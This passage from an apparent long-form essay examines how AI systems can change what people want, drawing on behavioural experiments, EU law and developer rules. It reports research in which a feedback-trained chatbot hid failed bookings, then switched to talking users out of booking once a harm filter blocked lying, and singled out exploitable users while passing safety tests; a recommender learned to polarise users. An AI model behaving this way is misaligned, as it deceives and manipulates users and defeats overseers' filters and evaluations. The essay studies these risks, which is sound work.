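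In the weeks after the fine began, the number of late parents rose instead of falling as expected, and settled at about twice its earlier level. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate until the study ended four weeks later.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. The first is that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and they learned from the 10-shekel fine that the consequences were mild. The second is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, but the fine made it a service with a price, and they still saw it as a service after the fine was removed. On the first explanation, parents learned something about the centre, while on the second they lost some of their wish not to impose on the teacher,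 which is much closer to a change in what they wanted. The researchers counted late arrivals but didn't measure attitudes, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The study was small, covered one city, and followed parents for only a month after the fine ended. The centres got the opposite of what they wanted, which also shows how easily incentives go wrong. That is some comfort to anyone worried about an AI that manages people through rewards, but such an AI can check its results and try something else.

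An AI can also change what people want by changing what is available to them. People who can't have something often stop wanting it without deciding to. The philosopher Jon Elster called the results adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training yourself to be content with what you have, and with learning from experience. Someone who prefers the country after trying life in the city has learned something about himself, while someone who never had the chance to leave his village may prefer it only because he had no alternative.

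Elster told them apart by asking what happens when the option comes back. The man who tried the city will probably still turn it down, but the fox may find that he likes grapes after all if somebody lowers the branch. By this test, an adaptive preference lasts only while the option is missing, but an AI that controls the options could keep it missing. If the landlord's AI stopped telling tenants about quieter flats, some of them might gradually conclude that they had never cared much about quiet. The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" did something like this to Stephen and Helen by putting them on different planets.

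Elster relies on examples and analysis, so we can't learn from his argument how often this happens or how quickly. He also recognised the opposite tendency, in which people want something more because they can't have it. If an AI took away the quiet flats, tenants might want them even more.

### Which route works best?

The three routes differ in how much they changed, for how long, and whether anyone could tell.

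| Route | Largest effects measured | Wants or behaviour? | How long it lasted | Would people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Cooperation 43 points higher at the end than without bots (Shirado and Christakis); a wish for AI companionship about 6 points stronger (Kirk and colleagues) | Behaviour in the bot experiment, wants in the chatbot trial | To the end of a 24-minute session; to the end of four weeks | Players who knew about the bots responded anyway |
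| Information | About 13 points on a policy after one conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues); about 2 points of warmth from a reordered feed (Piccardi and colleagues) | Policy attitudes, feelings and small donations | Down to 2 points after five to ten months; measured only the next day | They know when someone is arguing with them, but most missed a change in their feed |
| Incentives and options | Late parents roughly doubled (Gneezy and Rustichini) | Behaviour | At least four weeks after the fine ended | A fine is obvious, a missing option often isn't |

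The figures in the second column don't share a scale, so they shouldn't be used to rank the routes. Changing people's partners had the most striking effect on behaviour, but in a game designed to make partners matter. Information has the best evidence of changing what people say they want. The experimental evidence is most limited for incentives and options, although Bowles's argument suggests that over a working life they may change a person more deeply than relationships or information do.

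The effects that lasted seem to have been sustained by people's own later actions. Users of X followed new accounts and then read what those accounts posted. Parents who had grown used to coming late kept coming late. The effect of a single argument had no such support, and it faded. This pattern comes from a handful of very different studies, so it could easily be a coincidence. If it holds, though, an AI that wanted a lasting change would have reason to combine the routes, for instance by persuading a tenant to join the choir that rehearses in the courtyard, where the other singers would continue to influence the tenant.

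No experiment here changed people as much as a brain implant might, or turned someone who hated noise into someone who loved it. The invented scores of 96 and 90 for re-partnering and filtering were therefore too high for anything researchers have demonstrated in people. But these were mostly short trials of methods fixed in advance. The bots followed a rule, the browser extension promoted or demoted one kind of post, and the persuasive AIs used a strategy researchers gave them. None of these systems spent a year learning what worked on each person, or learned from its successes as a model does in training. However, the trials had advantages that an AI in the world might lack, such as paid, fully attentive participants and no rival arguing the other side.

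People can also notice the method without noticing how it changes them. The parents in Haifa knew about the fine from the day it began, but it is much less likely that they noticed a change in how they thought about the teacher's time.

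## Has this substitution been seen in trained AI systems?

None of those experiments tested whether a system that had learned by itself to influence people would switch methods when someone blocked the first one. The clearest example of such a switch so far is a language model that helped simulated customers book flights, hotels and restaurants. When researchers stopped it from learning to lie about failed bookings, it learned to talk customers out of booking.

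*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' approval. Developers usually pay people to judge a model's answers, but a user's thumbs-up is free, and some companies already train on it.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, as the landlord's tenants do. In each round of training, the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The researchers adjusted the model to make replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely, then repeated this with new conversations until the ratings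 stopped rising. They used about 128,000 different opening situations across four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as drink, gamble or steal | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants to book something, but the booking fails and the user can't see that | Hide the failure |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
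| Politics | Has a political opinion, sometimes an extreme one | Agree strongly |

Before this training, the model behaved well apart from some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

### From false bookings to second thoughts

In the booking setting, the model calls a booking tool that always returns an error. Users tend to give a low rating if the model mentions the error, so training pushes the model to conceal it. The model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on whether the user should book at all.

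The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out any conversations it judged harmful before training. A lie it caught could still have earned a high rating, but that rating no longer affected the model being trained. The filter's input included the failed booking, and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

With the filter in place, the model learned to steer users away from booking instead of lying to them. In one example, the booking system has failed, and a user who wants a weekend pass for a film festival wonders whether reading subtitles for several films will be tiring. The original model reports a technical problem and offers to try again. After training without the filter, the model invents ticket details and a price of $50. After training with the filter, it agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter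 film or a trailer before committing to a whole weekend, but doesn't mention the failure.

The model's claim about subtitles may well be true, and it encourages a doubt the user had already raised. A user who decides against the festival no longer needs a ticket, just as a tenant who stops minding the noise no longer needs thicker windows. The lie and the nudge both earn good ratings because neither requires the model to report that it failed. Once the filter had removed the lie, the nudge was the nearest unblocked strategy. Some nudging had already appeared without the filter, so the strategy wasn't new to the model.

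Williams and colleagues report this pattern under all four versions of the filter they tried. One used a plain instruction to look for harm, one used a longer set of principles, and one scored harm from 1 to 5 and discarded anything above 2. The fourth, which is closer to a penalty than a ban, kept the rejected conversations and used them to train the model away from them.

The filter still did some good, because a traveller who is talked out of a trip loses only the trip, while one with a false booking may end up with nowhere to sleep. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour in other settings too, though no version was clearly the best. However, the researchers think that talking users out of their plans is harder to detect. Customers would eventually have discovered the false bookings, but someone who has lost interest in a film festival has no particular reason to suspect that anything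 went wrong.

### Why the filter let it through

The researchers had expected the filter to work much better, so they looked at the conversations it had allowed. In the booking and advice settings, many were still manipulative, because the filter often failed to recognise subtle nudging as harmful. We would expect this gap from the heroin story.

The results in the therapy and politics settings are more surprising, because the model learned to behave harmfully even though the filter had removed much of the harmful material and left mostly borderline conversations. A post about the work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, suggests that the model may have extrapolated. If slightly more harmful replies consistently get better ratings than slightly less harmful ones, the model can learn that more harmful replies are rated higher and go on to produce replies that the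 filter would have removed.

Suppose the filter discards every reply with a harm score above 2, and users prefer replies that score 1.8 to replies that score 1.2. The model learns to be more encouraging, and soon it produces replies that score 4. The filter discards those, so the model can't learn anything from them, including that they are unwelcome.

If this explanation is right, a ban can fail even when the judge is right about every case. Suppose the landlord trains her AI on tenants' ratings and removes every conversation in which it manipulated someone. In the remaining conversations, tenants may still have given higher ratings when the AI played down the noise a little more. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation and didn't test it separately.

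### Targeting a few users

So far every simulated user had been exploitable, meaning that harmful replies could earn the model a good rating. The researchers accepted that this was unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so they added users who rewarded good advice. They also gave the model notes on each user's character, which described exploitable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

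Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to pick them out and behaved well with nearly everyone else. In one example, it replies to two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who shouts at his staff and has snapped at his wife. When the notes describe him as open to feedback, the model praises his honesty and suggests looking for the causes of his anger, but it tells him his staff are weak and he should yell at them more when the notes describe him as trusting the chatbot completely.

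The exploitable users fared almost as badly when they were 2 per cent of the population as when they were a much larger share. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs* argues that the number of such users probably matters more than their share. A model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5 per cent of its training text is about the city. Similarly, a service with millions of users would have plenty of examples even if very few of them were exploitable.

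The model could target exploitable users without any mention of gullibility in the notes. In another test, with equal numbers of both types, the only difference in the notes was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. It made more mistakes when the opening information was identical and it had to judge from the conversation. In that case, 75 per cent of its conversations with exploitable users were harmful, as were 20 per cent of those with the others.

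A ban is difficult to check when a model targets exploitable users. If 2 per cent of users are exploitable, an inspector who reads 50 conversations at random has about a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of theirs. Published tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the behaviour, as the model trained with 2 per cent exploitable users scored about the same on them as it had before training.

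Adding ordinary safety training didn't solve the problem. The researchers mixed in examples of harmless behaviour from two public collections, up to 75 per cent of the training data. This reduced harm slightly in some settings. In the therapy setting, it improved the model's scores on the published tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the model had become safer.

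### How far the booking result reaches

The users were language models, and nobody measured whether they still wanted to go to the festival. The model learned to discourage a desire and got good ratings for it, but the experiment doesn't show how many real customers would have changed their minds. Williams and colleagues call their result "feedback gaming". They deliberately avoid the word "tampering", which they think fits cases where a system changes people more deeply, for instance by altering their preferences or values.

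The booking setting was also artificial, since no real booking service fails every time. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, but the training was too unstable to produce a noticeable increase in harm. GPT-4o-mini was both the filter and, with different instructions, the judge that counted most of the harmful behaviours, so its mistakes could have affected both the filtering and the counts.

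To check whether Llama was a special case, the researchers repeated the feedback training with three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest more than three times Llama's size. Harmful behaviour rose substantially in these models too. This check tested the effects of training on users' approval in general, so it is weaker evidence for the switch from lying to dissuasion.

There is some evidence from real people, though the stakes were lower. According to Williams and colleagues, Wen and others found in 2024 that training on human judgements can lead a model to mislead the people who evaluate its answers to factual and coding questions. More recent experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which language models kept finding loopholes in simulated regulations as the penalties rose, provide some further support, although they weren't about changing what anyone wanted.

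The booking experiment is best read as an early result, because all its models are small and old by the standards of 2026. A better filter would presumably catch some of the nudging that GPT-4o-mini missed, but a more capable model might also nudge in subtler ways.

### Recommenders that change their users

Simulated recommender systems come closer to showing a change in preferences, because researchers can set the simulated users' preferences and track how they change. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built one that recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns a point for each click. Each simulated user has a separate probability of clicking on each kind of post. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts at 40 per cent for left-wing posts and 10 per cent for each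 of the other two kinds.

The researchers also let these preferences change. They programmed users to grow more attached to their own side whenever the recommender showed them posts from the other, drawing on studies in which people who saw opposing views on social media became more polarised. The recommender couldn't see a user's preferences and had to learn from clicks.

It learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

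Showing the strongly left-wing user eight right-wing posts instead of eight left-wing ones loses the recommender about 2.4 clicks, because he is 30 percentage points less likely to click each one. If 15 recommendations remain, the recommender still gains clicks overall as long as those posts raise his chance of clicking a left-wing post from 40 per cent to more than 56. In the simulation, that chance could rise as high as 75 per cent.

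Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it would recommend something different from what it would have learned to recommend through the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. Centrist users serve as a check, because the simulation gave the recommender no way to polarise them. It recommended what they already liked. The recommender also used the three-stage strategy on four types of user absent from its training.

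Tampering got hardly more clicks than a much cruder strategy. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that recommended the first ten posts at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It made only a few polarising recommendations, all by chance. Yet each time the researchers retrained their recommender, it learned to tamper again. So training can find even a small influence incentive. On the other hand, a designer who could steer training towards the cruder strategy would lose very few clicks.

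The researchers used a learning method that is guaranteed to eventually find the best strategy in a problem this small. Commercial recommenders use methods without that guarantee and might miss the best strategy. The researchers also built in the assumption that showing people opposing views would polarise them, so the simulation is evidence about what a recommender would do with such an effect, but doesn't measure how strong the effect is in real people.

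David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike had studied a broader version of the problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Kasirzadeh and Evans summarise it as showing that a system can make its job easier by changing its users or by attracting more users who are easy to recommend for. The landlord's AI used the second method when it let the complainers' leases run out. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that the 2020 paper used simple neural networks and a different kind of training from current recommenders.

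The simulated recommender had not been forbidden anything, so it demonstrates the incentive to change preferences but not the switch to another route when one is forbidden. Adding a ban to this simulation wouldn't help much, because showing people the other side's posts is the only way to polarise them there, so banning that would stop the polarisation. A proper test would need a simulation with several ways to change a user and a rule against one of them.

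### Did the model know it was getting round anything?

The booking model was never given the filter's instructions. The filter only selected which conversations to train on, so the model had no rule to interpret and no indication that its lies had been removed. It was given one written rule in the film festival example, in an error message that included an instruction not to provide incorrect information. After training without the filter, the model broke that rule outright.

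The researchers also asked trained models to write down their reasoning before replying. In one booking example, a user considering a trip to Bali worries about monkeys at the temples, and the flight search fails. The original model wrote that it would apologise for the error. After training on feedback alone, it wrote that mentioning the error would not be helpful. After training with the filter, it wrote nothing about the error and proposed suggesting other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys, which it described as showing empathy and building trust.

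The therapy model reasoned similarly. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him. In rare cases it wrote openly about exploiting someone's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues call the usual pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding reasons for what they are already inclined to do. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and they pressed the model unusually hard in their instructions to examine its motives.

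None of this is deliberate evasion like CelestAI's when it tells Lars that its methods don't meet its definition of coercion. To evade a rule deliberately, a model would have to know about a rule against changing what people want and choose another route because the rule didn't cover it. In the booking experiment, the ratings and the filter were enough to produce the switch without any such choice.

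## What do present laws and AI developers' own rules forbid?

The booking model learned to manipulate its users although nobody had asked it to. A company that sold such a chatbot in the European Union couldn't defend itself on that ground alone. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, issued the same month, it can apply to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without any human intending it. This prohibition looks much harder to evade than a ban on brain implants, but the article's other conditions narrow it considerably.

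An example helps compare this rule with others. Suppose Ruth, who is 30, subscribes to a companion app that its maker has trained to keep people talking. The app never lies to her. It is warmest on Friday evenings, when her friends usually meet. It will spend an hour asking about a quarrel with one of them but changes the subject when she mentions a good night out. After a year she sees her friends once a month instead of once a week, and she says she prefers it that way.

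### From subliminal messages to manipulation

The AI Act as the Commission first proposed it in 2021 would probably not have helped Ruth, because its ban covered only "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". Grady (2022), who quotes this wording in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, thought even this went too far. He considered the fear of technological mind control unfounded and expected the ban to discourage legitimate uses of AI that other laws already kept in check.

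In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the AI Act's ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques. Most of Parliament's wording remains in the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

| | 2021 proposal | Adopted text (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Aim or result | Used "in order to" distort behaviour | Distorting behaviour is either the objective or the effect |
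| What happens to the person | Material distortion of behaviour | Material distortion of behaviour, through an appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken |
| Harm, actual or likely | Physical or psychological | Significant |

The first two changes mean the prohibition can now cover indirect routes. The app works entirely through conversation, and its maker may never have meant to separate anyone from their friends, but neither fact now exempts it. The other two make the prohibition harder to apply. A regulator has to connect the influence to a decision, and the harm has to be significant, although it may now be financial as well.

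### What a regulator would have to show

The Commission says the article applies only when four conditions hold: someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system; the system uses one of the listed techniques; the technique materially distorts behaviour or is meant to; and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to follow. There must also be a plausible causal link between the last three. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding and each case needs its own assessment.

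Ruth's app clearly meets the first condition, and there is a good argument that it meets the second. The European Commission reads "subliminal" broadly, to include influence when people are unaware either of how it works or of how it affects their values. One of its examples is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. The Commission describes techniques as manipulative, whether or not anyone intended harm, if they are designed or objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities.

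The maker could reply that any manipulation was incidental. The Commission allows that defence if the company has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. The defence would be weak here because the app behaves this way consistently and was trained to do whatever kept people talking.

The maker could also argue that the app is honest, which would help against a charge of deception but might not defeat it. The Commission takes EU consumer law as a guide, and under that law the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way. The Commission also says that for its persuasion to be lawful, a system should be open about its objectives and help people weigh what it tells them, but Ruth's app has never told her that it gains from her staying in.

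For the third condition, the regulator could point to the invitations Ruth turned down. The Commission considers a decision informed only if the person knows the available options and how the AI might affect their behaviour, and Ruth didn't know how the app might affect hers. The regulator would normally ask how an average member of the affected group would respond, but it may look at a particular person when the manipulation is closely tailored. It would have to prove only that the app was capable of causing the distortion, not that the distortion had already occurred. But causation could still be hard to establish, because people in their thirties often drift away from their friends, and trials of companion chatbots have found no overall effect on people's relationships.

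The case would probably depend on whether the harm was "significant", which the AI Act doesn't define. The Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It gives two examples of companion apps. One uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to consequences such as suicidal behaviour, and may be unlawful. The other is designed to seem human and makes its users more engaged, but is in principle outside the prohibition because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency".

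Ruth is somewhere between them. If she became depressed, or tried to leave the app and couldn't, a regulator would have a strong case. If she is content but has fewer friends than she would have had, the regulator probably has no case, and the better the app is at making her content, the weaker the case becomes. Yet designers feared this second outcome when they thought of forbidding an AI to change people's desires.

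In one of the Commission's examples, a stop-smoking chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from cigarettes. They feel some discomfort, but their health improves, so the prohibition in Article 5(1)(a) doesn't apply, though other EU law might still restrict the chatbot. Because the Commission bases the prohibition on dignity and autonomy, a reader could reasonably have expected it to cover secret influence whatever the result. In practice it works more like a rule against harm than like the right against mental interference that Douglas defends. The landlord's AI might well comply with Article 5(1)(a) if it played sounds too quiet for tenants to notice and these made them harmlessly fond of the courtyard.

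The same threshold would probably exempt the booking model. Talking a customer out of a film festival while concealing a failed booking looks both manipulative and deceptive, but missing the festival is hardly significant harm.

Ruth would have more protection if she were 14. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and regulators don't have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The Commission's examples include a system that simulates human emotions and fosters unhealthy attachment in children, which may hamper their relationships with other people. Loneliness doesn't count as a social or economic situation because anyone can experience it, but the Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

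### Wants that have not yet become decisions

After four months, Ruth behaves as she did before, although her desires have changed. She has begun to find her friends tiring, but she still goes out every Friday because she has promised to.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, identified this gap in Parliament's draft. They argued that an AI that distorts what someone wants today may cause harmful behaviour much later. A rule about behaviour could miss the distortion because it has no visible effect at first. They proposed that the AI Act should also expressly forbid an AI to "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" the preferences of individuals or groups.

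The adopted text still refers to behaviour, but the Commission's guidelines also count effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, and they don't require harm to arrive by any particular date. A regulator could therefore act while Ruth was still going out, if it could show that she was likely to end up isolated and seriously harmed. But under this reading, a changed preference matters only as a step towards a harmful decision. If Ruth had stopped enjoying her friends' company but kept seeing them out of duty, the article wouldn't cover that loss.

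The proposed amendment would protect it. The amendment also does not require significant harm, so it might cover the sounds in the landlord's building and perhaps the stop-smoking chatbot. Franklin and colleagues define intent through conduct, so the word "purposefully" need not exempt an app that has no purposes in the ordinary sense. On the account they adopt, an AI intends an outcome if it had other options, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will bring it about and stands to gain from it. Ruth's app could meet this definition without anyone finding a motive in its program, though testing what it predicts would be difficult.

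"Distort" is harder, because every friend, book and advertisement changes preferences, and the amendment needs some way to tell a distorted preference from one that has merely changed. Franklin and colleagues suggest looking at whether the influence was covert, but they acknowledge that this can fail, since people can know that someone is guilt-tripping them and still give in. Keeping behaviour in the rule also has a practical benefit, because a regulator can count the Fridays Ruth stayed at home but would have to infer what she wanted and compare it with what she would have wanted without the app.

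### Rules about access to the brain

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that science and technology serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also directed legislators to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later the country's Supreme Court applied the amendment to Emotiv, an American company whose headsets record the brain's electrical activity. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the reform and had bought one of the headsets.

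The constitutional wording doesn't limit this protection to cases of significant harm, so it is a better basis than Article 5(1)(a) for objecting to an implant that leaves a tenant harmlessly cheerful. It helps Ruth much less, because her app doesn't record or stimulate her brain, and so the special protection for brain activity doesn't obviously apply. She would have to rely on the more general reference to mental integrity and persuade a court that a year of friendly conversation had violated hers.

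UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It mainly covers devices that measure or act on the nervous system, but it also covers other data that reveal mental states, such as eye movements. It might apply to a companion that watched Ruth's eyes through her phone's camera to judge her mood, but it's doubtful whether it would apply to one that only read her messages. The Recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on the laws that governments pass.

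Both texts deal well with direct attempts to rewrite human desires. But an AI could influence people without violating either text by talking to them, as most chatbots already do.

### What developers tell their models

Two large AI developers have written rules that fit Ruth's situation more closely than any of these laws do. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. Claude should be suspicious of any influence it would not be comfortable disclosing. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. When someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should care whether they have other support in their lives.

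An app that dwelt on quarrels to keep Ruth talking would fail the disclosure test, since she would presumably be upset to learn why it did so. It might not break the rule on reliance, because Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, and Ruth endorses hers now, though she might not have a year ago.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It treats selective emphasis and omission as possible forms of steering, which describes quite well how the app handles good and bad evenings. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section about real-world ties, under which a model should support the user's connections with other people and shouldn't encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself, even if the user regards it as a companion. Of all the rules considered here, this one most directly addresses the result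 that Ruth should worry about, and it doesn't require proof of serious harm.

These documents guide training, but a trained model may still break a written rule, as the booking model did. The rules also apply only to the developer's own models, and Ruth's app may run on another company's model. Even if it runs on Claude or a GPT model, the app maker's software may control when she gets a message. The model could behave well in every conversation while that software started the conversations at seven o'clock each Friday. A model that processed only one evening's conversation at a time would also be unlikely to detect a pattern that took a year to develop.

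For Ruth as an adult, with no diagnosed illness and no lies in the record, the rules come out roughly like this:

| Rule | Does it reach the app? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2021 proposal | Probably not | Whether ordinary conversation could count as subliminal |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) as adopted | Possibly | Whether losing touch with friends is significant harm, and whether the app caused it |
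| Amendment proposed by Franklin and colleagues | Probably | What distorts a preference, as opposed to changing it |
| Chile's constitution | Silent on the app's method | How far a court would extend mental integrity |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Mostly silent | Whether the app infers her mental state from bodily data |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes, if the app runs on Claude | Whose reflection counts, hers before the app or after it |
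| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes, if the app runs on an OpenAI model | Whether the model or the surrounding software does the isolating |

### Judging a strategy after someone has used it

A court or regulator, unlike a designer with a list of forbidden acts, can wait until the AI has done something and then ask what it was for. Nobody drafting the AI Act needed to foresee an app that becomes warmer on Fridays. If an authority obtained the maker's records and found that the app's warmth rose whenever Ruth had plans, it could conclude that the objective was to keep her at home, whatever the method. The European Commission accepts that the objective may be the company's or the system's own, even if it is implicit and nobody programmed it. The words "objective" and "significant" are vague, which troubles companies that want to know what they may build, but the vagueness also means that an optimiser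 can't search the text for the exact point where they stop applying.

The law may still come too late for Ruth, because her year is over by the time anyone judges it. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because breaking them carries the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

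A fine also changes a company's incentives much as a penalty changes an AI's score. Suppose that isolating its users raises a large company's turnover by 3 per cent, and that regulators catch one such company in ten. On average, even the maximum fine would cost it only 0.7 per cent of turnover, so the practice would still be profitable. The real chance of being caught is unknown. A year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. According to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the enforcement rules were to apply only from 2 August 2026, and countries were still choosing the responsible authorities.

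In the same report, the European Commission considered whether the list of prohibitions needed additions. Members of the public and organisations had repeatedly raised companion apps and addictive design. The Commission replied that Article 5 probably already prohibited the most harmful examples, and that it would monitor the rest. It had also heard that the separate list of high-risk uses, which companies may pursue under strict conditions, doesn't clearly cover tenant screening. A landlord's AI that filled a building with people who are easy to please might therefore escape that list as well.

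Legislators add prohibitions once a harm is plain enough. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans were patches in the sense used earlier, written after people had seen the damage. The victims of such images usually know that someone has wronged them, and many complain. Anyone may also complain to an authority about a breach of Article 5, but Ruth likes her evenings in, so she has no reason to.

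## Could a rule forbid the effect, or remove the motive?

AI researchers have developed two fixes that don't depend on Ruth complaining, or on anyone foreseeing how her app would influence her. One limits how far an AI may shift people's preferences by any means. The other changes the AI's goal so that it gains nothing from shifting them.

### A limit on the shift

Kanwal and Tran put the limit into mathematical form and call it bounded influence. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at time t, for example how much she wants company, quiet or money, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Let π be the AI's policy, which is its way of choosing what to do in each situation, and let π₀ be a baseline policy, which represents what would have happened otherwise. The induced preference shift at time t is the distance d between what we would expect her to want under each policy:

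Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

E is an expected value, the average over all the ways events might turn out. The AI may follow its policy only if the policy meets two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B is a budget for influence over the whole period, and δ is a ceiling at any one moment. The budget adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so a lasting change uses more of it than one that fades. Kanwal and Tran intend the ceiling to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far preferences can move from the baseline. With a ceiling of 10 points, a sudden jump of 9 is allowed, while a drift of 1 point a month exceeds the ceiling in the eleventh month.

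Neither condition mentions implants, neighbours, news or discounts, so the rule forbids any plan that would move the tenants' desires too far, even by a method nobody has thought of. The landlord's four bans couldn't do that. But Kanwal and Tran leave the designer to choose the distance, the budget, the ceiling and the baseline, and the choice of baseline alone can reverse the verdict.

### One app, three baselines

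Suppose a regulator checks Ruth's companion app every three months for a year, with a budget of 30 and a ceiling of 10. The regulator measures how much she wants to see her friends, which starts at 80 out of 100. With the app, her wish falls to 72, 64, 56 and 48. All these numbers are invented.

| Baseline | Her wish at each check | Largest distance from the app's result | Total distance | Verdict |
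|---|---|---|---|---|
| No companion app | 78, 76, 74, 72 | 24 | 60 | Fails |
| The rival app she would otherwise have used | 73, 66, 59, 52 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| Her wish at the start | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 32 | 80 | Fails |

The maker could argue that Ruth was going to download a companion anyway, so the fair comparison is with the rival. But if every maker measured its app against the others, all of them could pass while all their users stayed at home. Her starting wish is the easiest baseline to measure, but using it would attribute to the app the 8 points she would have lost without the app.

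Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on the setting. For a teaching program, it might be a human tutor, who changes pupils a good deal. They also accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

A distance also has no direction. If a better app encouraged Ruth to go out, and her wish rose to 83, 86, 89 and 92, its total distance from the no-app case would be 50, and it would fail too. To allow the app, somebody would have to decide which shifts count as improvements.

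Researchers who study real people usually use a control group as their baseline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and measures changes in belief and behaviour against a control condition. This method gives an average for a group, so a regulator can't use it to learn what Ruth herself would have wanted. It also requires people the AI hasn't influenced, who will be harder to find as more people use such systems.

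### Training a recommender to stay close

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried a related idea on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's taste and each item of content as directions on a circle. The closer the two directions, the more the user values the item. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one. The user's taste then drifts towards one that the coming feed seems likely to satisfy.

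The users started at around 130 degrees. The researchers made them more predictable near 80 degrees and most predictable near 270, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them to either position. With random recommendations, users mostly drifted towards one of these positions. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them to the other.

Carroll and colleagues chose two "safe" shifts in taste and treated anything far from them as suspect, rather than trying to define a bad shift. The first is no change from the user's initial taste. The second is a shift to the user's "natural" taste, which they would have developed with random recommendations. Ideally, the researchers say, natural taste would be what people developed if they could see all available content and fully control how their tastes changed. Nobody has data on such people, so the researchers use random recommendations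 as an approximation.

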